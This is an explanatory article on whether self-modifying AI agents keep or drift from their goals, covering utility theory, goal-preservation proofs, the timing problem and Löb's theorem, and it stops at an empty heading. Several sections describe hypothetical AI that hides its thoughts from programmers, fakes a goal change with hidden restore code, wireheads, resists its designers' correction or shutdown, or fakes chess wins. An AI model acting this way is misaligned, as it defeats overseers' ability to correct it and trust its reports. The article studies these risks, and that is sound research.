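# Goal stability under self-modification: do ill-defined goals drift toward a simple objective?

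## What does it mean for an agent to revise its own goals?

Goal stability means keeping the same aims over time. It is a topic in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that studies idealised decision-makers. An agent here is anything that picks actions with some outcome in view, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a future AI system able to rewrite its own code. An agent that can rewrite itself can also change its goals, and researchers have argued since the 2000s about where that would lead. Most of the argument concerns agents with clear goals. A smaller body of work deals with agents whose goals are vague, conflicting or changeable. Some researchers in this area suspect that such an agent would keep revising its goals until it reached one fixed objective, perhaps a very simple one, and far from anything its makers intended.

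### Goals and utility functions

An agent's goal structure is whatever in it determines what it pursues. In a chess program that may be an explicit formula for scoring positions. In a person it is closer to a crowd of competing drives, and in some AI systems part of it is a written statement of values. Theorists mostly work with the tidiest case, the utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When the agent cannot be sure what an action will bring about, it weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total:

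EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s runs over the states of the world that could follow it, P is the probability of each state given the action, and U is the utility function. An agent has coherent preferences if the formula yields all its choices with a single U.

It matters a lot what U assigns numbers to. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the values of self-improving machines, considers a function that assigns value to states of affairs. It distinguishes this from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing a numerical reward. A system that pursues only the reward may take control of the channel that delivers it and ignore the task, a failure known as wireheading.

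If the utility function can instead range over an agent's whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, as a commenter points out in *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?*. One such function assigns 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses a stricter definition that a system can fail to meet, on which its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. The essay doubts that real systems fit this definition, though its author labels the whole essay low-confidence speculation. The claim that an agent settles on one objective is a prediction only under something like this stricter definition.

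Agents want some things for their own sake (terminal goals) and others only as means (instrumental goals). A commuter who wants to catch the 7.40 train to get to work has an instrumental goal, and she drops it without regret when she learns that the line is closed. Changing instrumental goals in light of new facts is ordinary planning, but changing terminal goals is puzzling. The distinction can blur, as when a man starts earning money to support his family and eventually wants it for its own sake.

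A goal is well specified if it ranks all the outcomes the agent can face and always ranks them the same way. A goal can meet this definition without being a good one, as "Maximise the number of paperclips" does.

### Changing oneself

An agent modifies itself when it changes its own code, weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), instructions or memory, including the parts that set its goals. People do a modest version of this. For example, a smoker who takes a drug to blunt her craving is deliberately changing what she will want next month. Goal drift, by contrast, is a change in what an agent pursues that nobody, including the agent, intended. An AI assistant that shortens its own notes to save space might cut a caveat from its instructions in the process and change its goals by accident.

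An agent can also revise its goals without changing its own code, by influencing the people who supply them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that learn their values from programmers or other people while they operate. Such an agent already has some values before it learns better ones, and its current values give it a motive to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong proposes a design that avoids this motive by making the agent indifferent to how the learning turns out.

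An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to leave its goals and decision rules alone even though it could inspect and alter them at will. An agent with a well-specified goal has a reason to do so, since a successor with other goals would serve the present goal worse. This is the argument for goal preservation. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above some threshold of "good enough", lacks such a reason. It would accept staying a satisficer, but it would also accept rewriting itself as a maximiser, because a maximiser would clear the threshold too.

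### Four ways for goals to be ill-defined

Some agents have preferences that leave some options unranked, which theorists call incomplete preferences. For example, a woman has two job offers, one as a teacher and one at a law firm, and prefers neither. The firm then offers her £500 more, and she still prefers neither. She cannot have been indifferent between the original offers, because then the extra money would have made her prefer the firm.

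Other goal structures rank every option, but the ranking changes over time. At eleven at night, a man would rather get up at six and run than sleep until eight, so he sets an alarm. At six he would rather sleep, so he turns it off. Both rankings are definite, but acting on either one frustrates the other.

Parts of an agent may also conflict with each other at the same moment. *ricraz's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a description of the mind as a set of "shards", learned drives that activate in particular situations and bid for plans. When a child sees a juice pouch, the juice-shard bids for plans that end in drinking juice, and other shards may bid for something else. The resulting plan has to integrate them somehow. There may be no fact about what the child "really" wants beyond the outcome of the bidding.

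The last kind of problem stays hidden until circumstances change. A vegetarian might follow a rule against eating animals for thirty years without difficulty, until a shop begins to sell meat grown from cells in a vat. Her concept of eating an animal doesn't settle whether this meat counts, so she must extend it one way or the other before her goal can guide her choice. A powerful AI might meet such cases constantly, because it could create situations that nobody had in mind when its concepts formed.

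An agent with incomplete preferences has to add to them, and one with conflicting preferences has to resolve the conflict. If a concept in an agent's goals fails, the agent has to reinterpret that concept, and its old goals may not determine how. An argument that an agent would fix one of these problems does not automatically apply to the others.

### Three meanings of "simple"

People who worry that goals will collapse into something simple use "simple" in at least three senses. One is that the objective is short to describe, which depends on the concepts the agent already has. "Maximise the total happiness of all minds" is a short description for an agent that has the concept of happiness, but the same goal might take volumes to describe to an agent that lacks it.

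An objective may instead be narrow, giving weight to only a few features of the world. Narrow goals can take a long time to state. For example, preserving one medieval cathedral exactly as it stands is a very narrow goal, but fully describing it would take a very long text. The happiness goal is brief but very broad.

An objective may also be simple in the sense that it is easy to satisfy. An agent that wants a counter in its own memory to show its highest value can achieve this quickly, though it may then want to protect the counter. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a goal that is narrow and short to describe, but it can never finish pursuing it. This difference matters for safety because an agent with nothing left to gain has less reason to acquire resources. Theorists who predict a "simple objective" are best read as predicting one with a short description. Showing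 that it would also be narrow or easy to satisfy requires separate arguments.

### The thesis in its proponents' words

The thesis that ill-defined goals drift toward a simple objective has circulated more in forum discussions than in papers. One statement of it appears in the comments on Armstrong's post *AI-created pseudo-deontology* (LessWrong, 12 February 2015). A commenter asked whether he had looked at AIs without utility functions, and someone, apparently Armstrong himself, replied that they tend not to be stable. The commenter answered that this was their appeal, since people would want a machine with sensible defaults that updates on new information, whereas "Stability leads to Clippy", the forum's nickname for an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The apparent Armstrong responded that there are many bad stable outcomes, and that an agent whose way of updating itself is not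 stable "will eventually fall into one of them, because they're attractor states". He said that preventing this would require defining "sensible" so that the agent never entered such a state, which amounts to creating a zone of stability instead of a single stable point. He was unsure that this would be any easier to build than a good fixed goal.

The commenters asked him why well-adjusted adults do not drift into being sociopaths. He credited social pressure, which people lack the power to ignore, and evolution, which is good at producing robust designs. Neither would restrain a superintelligent machine. He added that he would start to worry about humans too if they began to modify themselves freely.

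The attractor argument depends heavily on the claim that an agent revising its goals will eventually enter an absorbing state, which is one it can never leave. Suppose that every revision has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of landing the agent in such a state. The chance that it is still unsettled after n revisions is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If the probability is exactly 1% each time, about 37% of agents are still unsettled after 100 revisions, and fewer than 1% after 500. But if an agent gets better at foreseeing where its revisions lead, the probability may fall with each revision instead of staying above a fixed minimum. If it is 1/(n + 1)² at the nth revision, for example, half of all such agents never settle. The attractor argument gives no reason to expect one case over the other. It also shows only that many of the absorbing states within reach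 are bad, not that most are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a longer story with a similar ending. A company trains a research AI, perhaps just to obey orders safely. Its preferences are unreadable inside its neural networks, and parts of the system modify themselves. Six times, the programmers catch it forming the goal of hiding its thoughts, but they miss the seventh. It builds another agent in the environment, which improves itself more freely, until the whole arrangement "shakes out into the convergent shape of expected utility". The resulting utility function descends from a criterion that originally concerned something like a reward counter on a chip. Under that function, the best use of matter might be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip.

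According to Yudkowsky, this is what the paperclip example originally meant. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* also notes that many people took the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, when he meant one whose makers had given it some other goal. He presents the account as his best guess and remarks that prediction is hard. The thesis depends on a messy system coming to have a utility function, but his only explanation for that step is that "undefined things happen". The paperclips also don't show that the resulting objective is simple, because a universe full of identical molecules can be the optimum of a long and complicated function.

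### Why would a fixed goal appear at all?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) challenged this way of thinking in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, which lists assumptions common in writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first two are that an AGI has one terminal goal and that this goal is a fixed part of its structure, which its internal dynamics will never alter on their own. The third is that an outermost loop aimed at that goal, which the post calls a "wrapper", decides when and how to use each of the system's abilities. The usual defence is that an agent with a wrapper would resist changes to its goal. nostalgebraist accepts this but replies that it "does not explain why the structure would emerge in the first place".

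The post's main example is humans, who surpassed the other apes without any visible wrapper. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. They can reason from means to ends in almost any domain without treating all of life as one such calculation. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AGI's preferences must be consistent, only on whether they must be fixed. In a follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), nostalgebraist argues that agents with a wrapper are inevitably hard to align with human wishes in ways that agents without one might not be. An AGI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

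One reply under the original post tries to supply the missing explanation. Suppose Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, and the woman and the wolf want very different things. Each has a reason to chain up or cure the other, but they might also agree to merge into a single agent that pursues a compromise, which would spare them both an endless conflict. An agent can therefore want stability without having a stable goal, because its successive selves can all favour stability while disagreeing about whose goal should win. This answers nostalgebraist for agents like Alice, whose two selves each know exactly what they want. The challenge still stands for the woman with two job offers and the vegetarian in front of the vat-grown meat, because they have no finished goal to lock in.

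### Three claims in one

The thesis joins together three claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the next.

The claim is that an agent revising its goals eventually reaches goals it would no longer choose to change. Much of the support comes from arguments about coherence. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* sets out a simple argument that we should expect AGIs to behave as if maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* treats incoherence as a constant pressure on an agent to revise its preferences, whether or not its behaviour looks incoherent from outside. Such pressure does not guarantee that the agent will reach stable goals. An agent that cycled through the same goals forever would refute the claim, while one that stopped with some options still unranked would satisfy it without ever acquiring a utility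 function. Armstrong has warned that where an agent stops may also depend on a merely local rule, under which revision ends as soon as the agent's current goals call for no more of it.

The resting point is simple. This does not follow from the claim about rest. An agent with fifty drives could settle the conflicts among them by giving each a weight and adding them up:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₅₀u₅₀

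The sum of an agent's drives is a single, fixed, coherent utility function, but its description is as long as the list of drives. Anyone who expects the agent to end up with a short objective has to explain why drives would drop out or merge into something shorter to describe.

The result is more dangerous than a well-specified goal. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore also expects revision but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the familiar disaster stories describe machines with a deep logical incoherence in their design, and that a real AGI would most likely detect the flaw and modify itself to become less unstable and probably safer. Like Yudkowsky's story, this is a conjecture about which way the repairs would go, and stability alone does not favour either one.

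The comparison also depends on whether the agent's makers specified the right goal. If they did, nearly any drift from it is a loss. But unsettled goals might be better than a subtly wrong goal that the agent defends, provided that the agent with unsettled goals stays corrigible. A corrigible agent is willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or shut it down while its goals are still changing.

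## Why would an agent with a well-defined goal keep it?

Anyone who expects a self-revising agent to settle on a goal needs to explain why it would keep that goal. The usual explanation is the argument for goal preservation, which concerns agents whose goals are clear from the start. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008 and expected it to hold for any sufficiently intelligent system.

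### The argument for goal preservation

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) The machine hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and a maker of thumbtacks would produce very few. It turns down the switch, as it would turn down a plan to throw away its wire, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It doesn't have to be attached to its goal or value consistency to make this choice.

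A well-known illustration puts Gandhi in the machine's place. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want people to die, and he foresees that he would kill some of them if he took the pill, so he refuses. He would refuse even if the pill also made him perfectly happy as a murderer, because he bases the choice on what he wants now. A long series of weaker pills, each of which changes him only a little, is a harder case.

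In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask how an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He finds that its choices would be biased towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping more options open later. These biases are weaker than a universal drive, and Gallow thinks that together they give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines would probably bring catastrophe.

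### The Gödel machine and Hibbard's proposition

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent that follows this argument. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code at any step, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reports Schmidhuber's conclusion that such a machine can replace its utility function only if it first proves the replacement useful by its current one. A Gödel machine that values winning at chess could easily justify a faster search procedure, but to adopt the goal of winning at draughts, it would have to prove that the new goal would help it win more games of chess. Whether a machine could find the proofs it needs about its own successors is a separate problem.

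Hibbard proved a similar result. In his model, a policy is a rule that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns an action and the policy to use next. The agent chooses the pair with the highest expected value. If several pairs tie and one of them keeps the current policy, the agent chooses that one. Hibbard took this rule of strict improvement from Schmidhuber, and he defends it by arguing that an agent has no reason to bother changing itself for no gain.

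He also assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and that the environment can neither read nor alter its program. Under these conditions the agent keeps its present policy after every possible history, and so never changes its utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better after some history, it would still have to be better after some later observation. But the present policy already picks the best available action and successor after every history, so no other policy can be better.

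Without the rule about ties, the agent might switch between policies that it rates equally. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that Hibbard shows only that at least one of the best policies doesn't modify itself. They add that this is true even for an agent that has no idea how a rewrite would affect it. They wanted a guarantee that covers all the best policies, however the agent breaks ties.

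### Three ways to value a rewrite

In their model the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes at that step. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up these numbers over time, shrinking each step's contribution by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

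The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. The agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current one again. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities by assuming that it can make any rewrite at any moment. If an agent with every rewrite open to it makes only harmless ones, an agent with fewer options should be no more dangerous. They also show that changing the utility function is as powerful as changing the policy, because every policy maximises some utility function.

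What such an agent does depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action. Write h for the history so far, a for the action, and h′ for the history one step later. Let u_now and π_now be the present utility function and policy, and u_next and π_next the ones that the action would install. V(h′; π) is the value of carrying on from h′ with policy π, and E is the average over the percepts that might come back. The paper compares three formulas:

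Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ V(h′; π_now)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′; π_now)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′; π_next)]

When calculating the value function V, the ignorant and realistic agents score every later step with their current utility function, u_now, while the hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step.

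The paper's example of a hedonistic agent is a general-purpose AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command resets its utility function to the constant 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing this constant function is optimal for every hedonistic agent. They worry that the agent, which no longer cares about chess, may still care about staying in existence to keep receiving maximum utility, and so might be hard to switch off. It might also not care whether anyone switches it off. The paper leaves open which of these would happen and when.

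An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but predicts that it will keep following its present policy, whatever it does to itself. It therefore gives an action the same value whether or not the action also rewrites the agent. Such an agent has no incentive to change or to avoid changing, so it could wreck its own circuitry by accident. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment will typically build one like this.

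The realistic agent uses its present goal to evaluate a future in which its modified self chooses the actions. A realistic chess player predicts that a successor with a constant utility function would value every move equally and win fewer games, so it leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove this under three conditions. The initial policy must be optimal by the realistic formula. The initial utility function must depend only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on whether it has rewritten itself. The agent's beliefs must not depend on rewrites either, so a rewrite by itself never changes what the agent expects to observe. If these conditions hold, then at every later step, whatever the agent has observed, the policy in force picks an action worth exactly as much, by the original utility function, as the action the original policy would have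 picked.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept at least a small probability, so installing that successor has a strictly lower expected value than installing the original policy, and an agent choosing optimally won't do it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

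This permits harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the same decisions with less computation. It also means designers don't have to penalize self-modification in the utility function, which might block useful changes along with dangerous ones. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might contain terrible instructions for histories that never come up.

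### A worked example

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent's current policy earns 0.5 per step. Continuing with that policy is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent could instead rewrite its utility function to the constant 1, after which it would stop working.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Keep | Rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Present | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
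| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | Present | The one it installs | 5 | 0 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every future step, so it values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The realistic agent values it at 0, because an idle future is worthless by its present function. If it did one last step of work while making the change, the rewrite would be worth 0.5, still far below 5. The ignorant agent expects the work to continue whether or not it makes the change, so it values both options at 5. A different discount factor would change these values but not their order.

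Suppose instead that the rewritten agent kept working out of habit and still earned 0.5 a step. The realistic agent would then be indifferent to the change and might make it. This is why Everitt and colleagues call the best policies only "essentially" non-modifying. A realistic agent protects the value it expects, as judged by its current goal, and cares about the text of its utility function only insofar as it affects that value.

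A realistic agent performs well by its original utility function almost by definition, as the paper concedes, because its formula is the expected total of that utility. The more useful lesson is that a designer could easily fail to build such an agent. Standard reinforcement learning rewards an agent for high scores at each future step, and the paper warns that this can produce the hedonistic formula once the agent can change how it keeps score.

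Miller and colleagues would object to calling such cases exceptions to goal preservation. They argue that when a machine takes to wireheading, its makers were wrong about its goal, which was always a high reading on its internal meter. Everitt and colleagues treat wireheading as a separate problem, but the same explanation would also fit the hedonistic chess player. This explanation preserves the principle that agents judge new goals by old ones, but makes it less informative, because before the bug turned up, the makers could not have told from the machine's play which of the two goals it had.

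If a realistic agent starts with the wrong utility function, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers wanted the function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent may prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected score. And the theorem doesn't rule out the chess player hacking the chessboard program to report victories, because that would change its percepts but not its utility function.

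### When a rational agent does change its goal

The two independence conditions in the theorem rule out some ordinary situations, such as one where other agents can read an agent's goals. Rewriting the goals then changes how the others treat the agent, and therefore what it observes afterwards. Hibbard's requirement that the environment cannot read the agent's program rules out this situation too.

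Suppose a neighbour offers better tools to the agent that earns 0.5 a step, on condition that the agent comes to care about the neighbour's garden. The agent will spend some of its time gardening, but the tools let it earn 0.7 a step by its old standard. The change is worth 7, against 5 for staying as it is, so an agent that reasons realistically should accept.

Omohundro had already allowed for cases like this. He suggested that an agent might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and show the change to a rival, making an attack less likely. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which could help it strike deals. Miller and colleagues set out three conditions they expect to hold in most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how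 other agents will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

In their simplest example, an AI wants Alice to be nice and promises to reward her afterwards. Alice knows the AI will have nothing to gain from rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is mean. Both would do better if the AI visibly rewrote itself to hate breaking its word. A reputation for honesty might make promises credible among people, but it works less well for agents that can rewrite themselves. An AI caught cheating could make itself love honesty the next day and win back its partners, so it has less to lose by cheating, and its partners know that.

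An agent that changes its goal to influence other agents won't necessarily become nicer. For example, if two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree, one that visibly detests any share below $80 will probably get $80, unless the other detests such shares too. An agent would prefer to fake the change if it could, perhaps by hiding code that would later restore its old goal. Other agents would look for that code. So would the agent itself once its goal had really changed, because it would no longer want the old one back.

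An agent can also lose its original goal through a series of changes that it approves. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each changing its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser approved both changes and ended up opposed to paperclips. It could have protected its original goal by making the first change conditional, so that it would accept later changes only if they also served that goal. But this condition would give an ally less reason to trust it.

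How much an agent changes its goal to please others depends on how powerful those others are. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it has no need to please anyone and keeps its goal. If a few other agents are also powerful, it will probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues also consider extreme competition, in which many AIs with the same technology fight over scarce resources, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they fail to coordinate. Each AI would then have to devote more and more of its utility function to influencing the others, until nearly all the survivors wanted nearly the same thing. Even agents that began with clear and very different goals could therefore converge on a single objective suited to survival. The assumption that they would fail to coordinate is doubtful, because agents that can inspect one another's goals should find it easier than most to enforce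 a truce. Miller and colleagues accept that even partial visibility would make such an agreement more stable, though cheating would remain possible.

The theorem's other independence condition fails when a goal refers to the agent's own goals. An agent might get utility from changing its utility function, or prefer one with a particular form. Omohundro also mentioned an agent that uses substantial resources to store its utility function, so a shorter one would free up resources it needs. An agent can also appear to change its goal without doing so. Suppose an AI wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Finding a proof may completely change its behaviour, but its utility function stays the same.

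### The timing problem

The argument so far assumes that an agent makes a mistake if it drops a useful goal for no good reason. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Arguments for goal preservation rely only on means-rationality, because they are meant to apply whatever an agent's ends are. But means-rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it has, so it doesn't require an agent to pursue a goal it has already dropped.

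The LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night, then declines when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday. She never fails to act on a goal she has, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational, but he claims that abandoning the goal isn't irrational.

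The natural reply is that Ronya acted irrationally on Monday, when she still had the goal and knowingly arranged to fail at it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will have dropped by the time it fails, because the agent never fails at the goal while it still has it.

One critic in the discussion thinks this answer confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. In his example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She knows this but doesn't press it. Pressing the button is a means like any other, so she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall, regardless of what she wants on the second.

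The critic's reply has the advantage of placing the mistake at a single moment. Philosophers largely agree that rationality governs how a person's attitudes fit together at one time. For example, someone who intends an end and believes that a step is necessary for it ought to intend that step. Ferrero (2012) notes in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that it is much less obvious that rationality also constrains how attitudes at different times fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes series of choices that serve a person badly even though each choice looks perfectly suited to her concerns. The timing problem would have real force if Marian's case were of that kind, but her decision about the button doesn't look right even on its own.

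Another commenter compares two agents by what they maximise. Let V₀ be an agent's values today, Vₜ its values at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) protects its present values. One that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) would like to switch at once to values that are very easy to satisfy, like the hedonistic agent. Every way the commenter knows of formalising a goal that doesn't protect itself seems strange to him.

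Southan replies that his argument assumes neither kind of agent. It requires only that abandoning a goal dissatisfy nothing, not that it satisfy anything. By his count, Ronya has no failures whether she keeps her goal or drops it, so she is indifferent. But she is indifferent only because she is counting failures. If she counted the cakes she will eat while she still wants them, she would get one by keeping the goal and none by dropping it. So an agent that is trying to get as much of something as possible has a reason to keep its goal, even under Southan's way of assigning goals to times.

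Some of the disagreement is about what a goal is. One commenter argues that a person who claims to have the goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't have that goal. Southan prefers to count any terminal goal, whether or not the agent cares about it, because a superintelligence might not care about things as people do. He also points out that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a reason to avoid becoming a person who does it, but that we can't assume moral facts of that kind when arguing for goal preservation. This weakens the Gandhi example, since readers may agree that he should refuse the pill because murder is wrong, and the paperclip machine has no such reason to refuse to switch to making thumbtacks.

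What a machine calculates matters more for predicting its behavior than whether dropping a goal counts as irrational. A realistic agent will turn down the pill whether or not rationality requires it to. Southan found it plausible that AIs will have goals that protect themselves, for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone. The commenter who suggested this pointed out that people are roughly like that, that current AIs seem to be a little like that, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. The timing problem counts against the stronger claim that any rational agent must guard its goals. Everitt and colleagues give a more practical reason to doubt that claim, since their hedonistic and ignorant agents can each follow their formula perfectly and still lose the goal they started with.

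### A goal to judge by

Every version of the argument relies on a present goal that can rank the possible futures. Gandhi has a definite view about murder, and the realistic formula includes u_now. The woman who prefers neither the teaching job nor the law firm has no present goal that ranks those two careers. Suppose she could take a pill that would make her want to teach. By her present preferences, the life that follows would be neither better nor worse than life at the firm. If she followed Hibbard's rule and changed only for a strict improvement, she would refuse the pill and stay undecided. If she accepted any change that wasn't worse, she might take that pill, or just as easily one that made her want to be a lawyer.

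The man with the alarm clock does have a ranking, but it changes with the hour. Like Alice and her wolf, he has a reason at each of the two times to get rid of the ranking he holds at the other. The same reasoning that leads a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal gives him a motive to change himself.

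## Can an agent that wants to keep its goal succeed in doing so?

Everitt and colleagues proved that a "realistic" agent keeps its goal, but they gave it abilities that no real machine has. It can work out the value of any successor, it always picks the best option, and its utility function covers every history it could observe. An agent without these abilities might try to keep a well-specified goal and still lose it, because it can't check its successors, its small mistakes accumulate, or it learns that the world doesn't contain the things its goal is about.

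### Löb's theorem

A cautious agent could insist on a mathematical proof that a rewrite is safe before making it, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. It would need a proof system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P, and □P is the statement, in the language of T, that a proof of P in T exists.

It seems harmless to add that whatever T proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can almost never prove this about itself:

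If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, built to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Assume that T ⊢ (□P → P).

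1. Anyone with a proof of S can extend it to a proof of P, because S states that P follows once a proof of S exists. T can verify this, so T ⊢ (□S → □P).
2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□S → P).
3. But "□S → P" is equivalent to S, so T ⊢ S.
4. T can confirm that this proof of S exists, so T ⊢ □S. Step 2 then gives T ⊢ P.

### Why an agent that relies on proofs cannot approve its equal

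*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies the theorem to agents that build other agents. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to pass its important properties on to its successor, which passes them on in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

Suppose an agent runs a reactor and its goal G is to keep the temperature below a fixed limit. It takes an action b only if T ⊢ (b → G), so it never acts without a proof that the action will keep the reactor cool. It now considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, since it would hardly need a successor whose every move it could work out for itself. It has to argue from the successor's design:

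1. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof that the action achieves G. The agent can read this in the successor's code, so T ⊢ (the successor does b → □(b → G)).
2. The agent needs to conclude that the action really will achieve G. For this it needs T ⊢ (□(b → G) → (b → G)), for every b the successor might choose.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves that line only for those actions b where T ⊢ (b → G) already.

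The agent would therefore have to find its own proof for every action the successor might take. If T did contain the line in step 2 for all actions, the result would be worse, because T would prove that every action achieves G, including pulling out the control rods.

The agent may reject a safe successor only because it can't prove that the successor is safe. The successor could even be the same agent the next day, with its code unchanged. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a failure of self-trust, since such a system cannot certify its own future reasoning.

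The same paper discusses another limit, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. This is less of a problem for a cautious agent, which can reject any change it can't tell is an improvement. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because it stops the agent from approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does, which ought to be the clearest case.

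### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can prove that a successor with a weaker proof system is safe. If its own system is T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor's own successor must use a still weaker system. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms stacked on top of each other can approve a hundred generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

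Restricting the agent to short proofs doesn't help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of Löb's theorem, based on work by Andrew Critch, in which □ₖ means "has a proof of at most k symbols". If the system can verify □ₖP → P for all large k, then once k is large enough it proves P within the limit. The paper applies this result to two programs that each cooperate only if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. With a large enough search limit, both find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem creates trust here because finding the proof makes each program cooperate, whereas proving that the reactor will stay cool has no effect on its temperature.

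Another option is to prevent the agent from modifying part of itself. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with tiling research, suggests assuming a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm while everything beneath it grows more powerful. This might make it easier to show that a system keeps its desirable properties, but the system can't improve the fixed part. The commenter accepts that aligning an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence would still require dealing with the obstacle.

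Engineers who build self-improving software mostly test each new version rather than rely on proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code and keep the edits that score well on programming benchmarks. They find that an agent's score is a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. An agent that chooses its successors by score can therefore choose badly even when it is selecting only for programming skill, which is far easier to test than a goal.

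### Trusting a successor without proof

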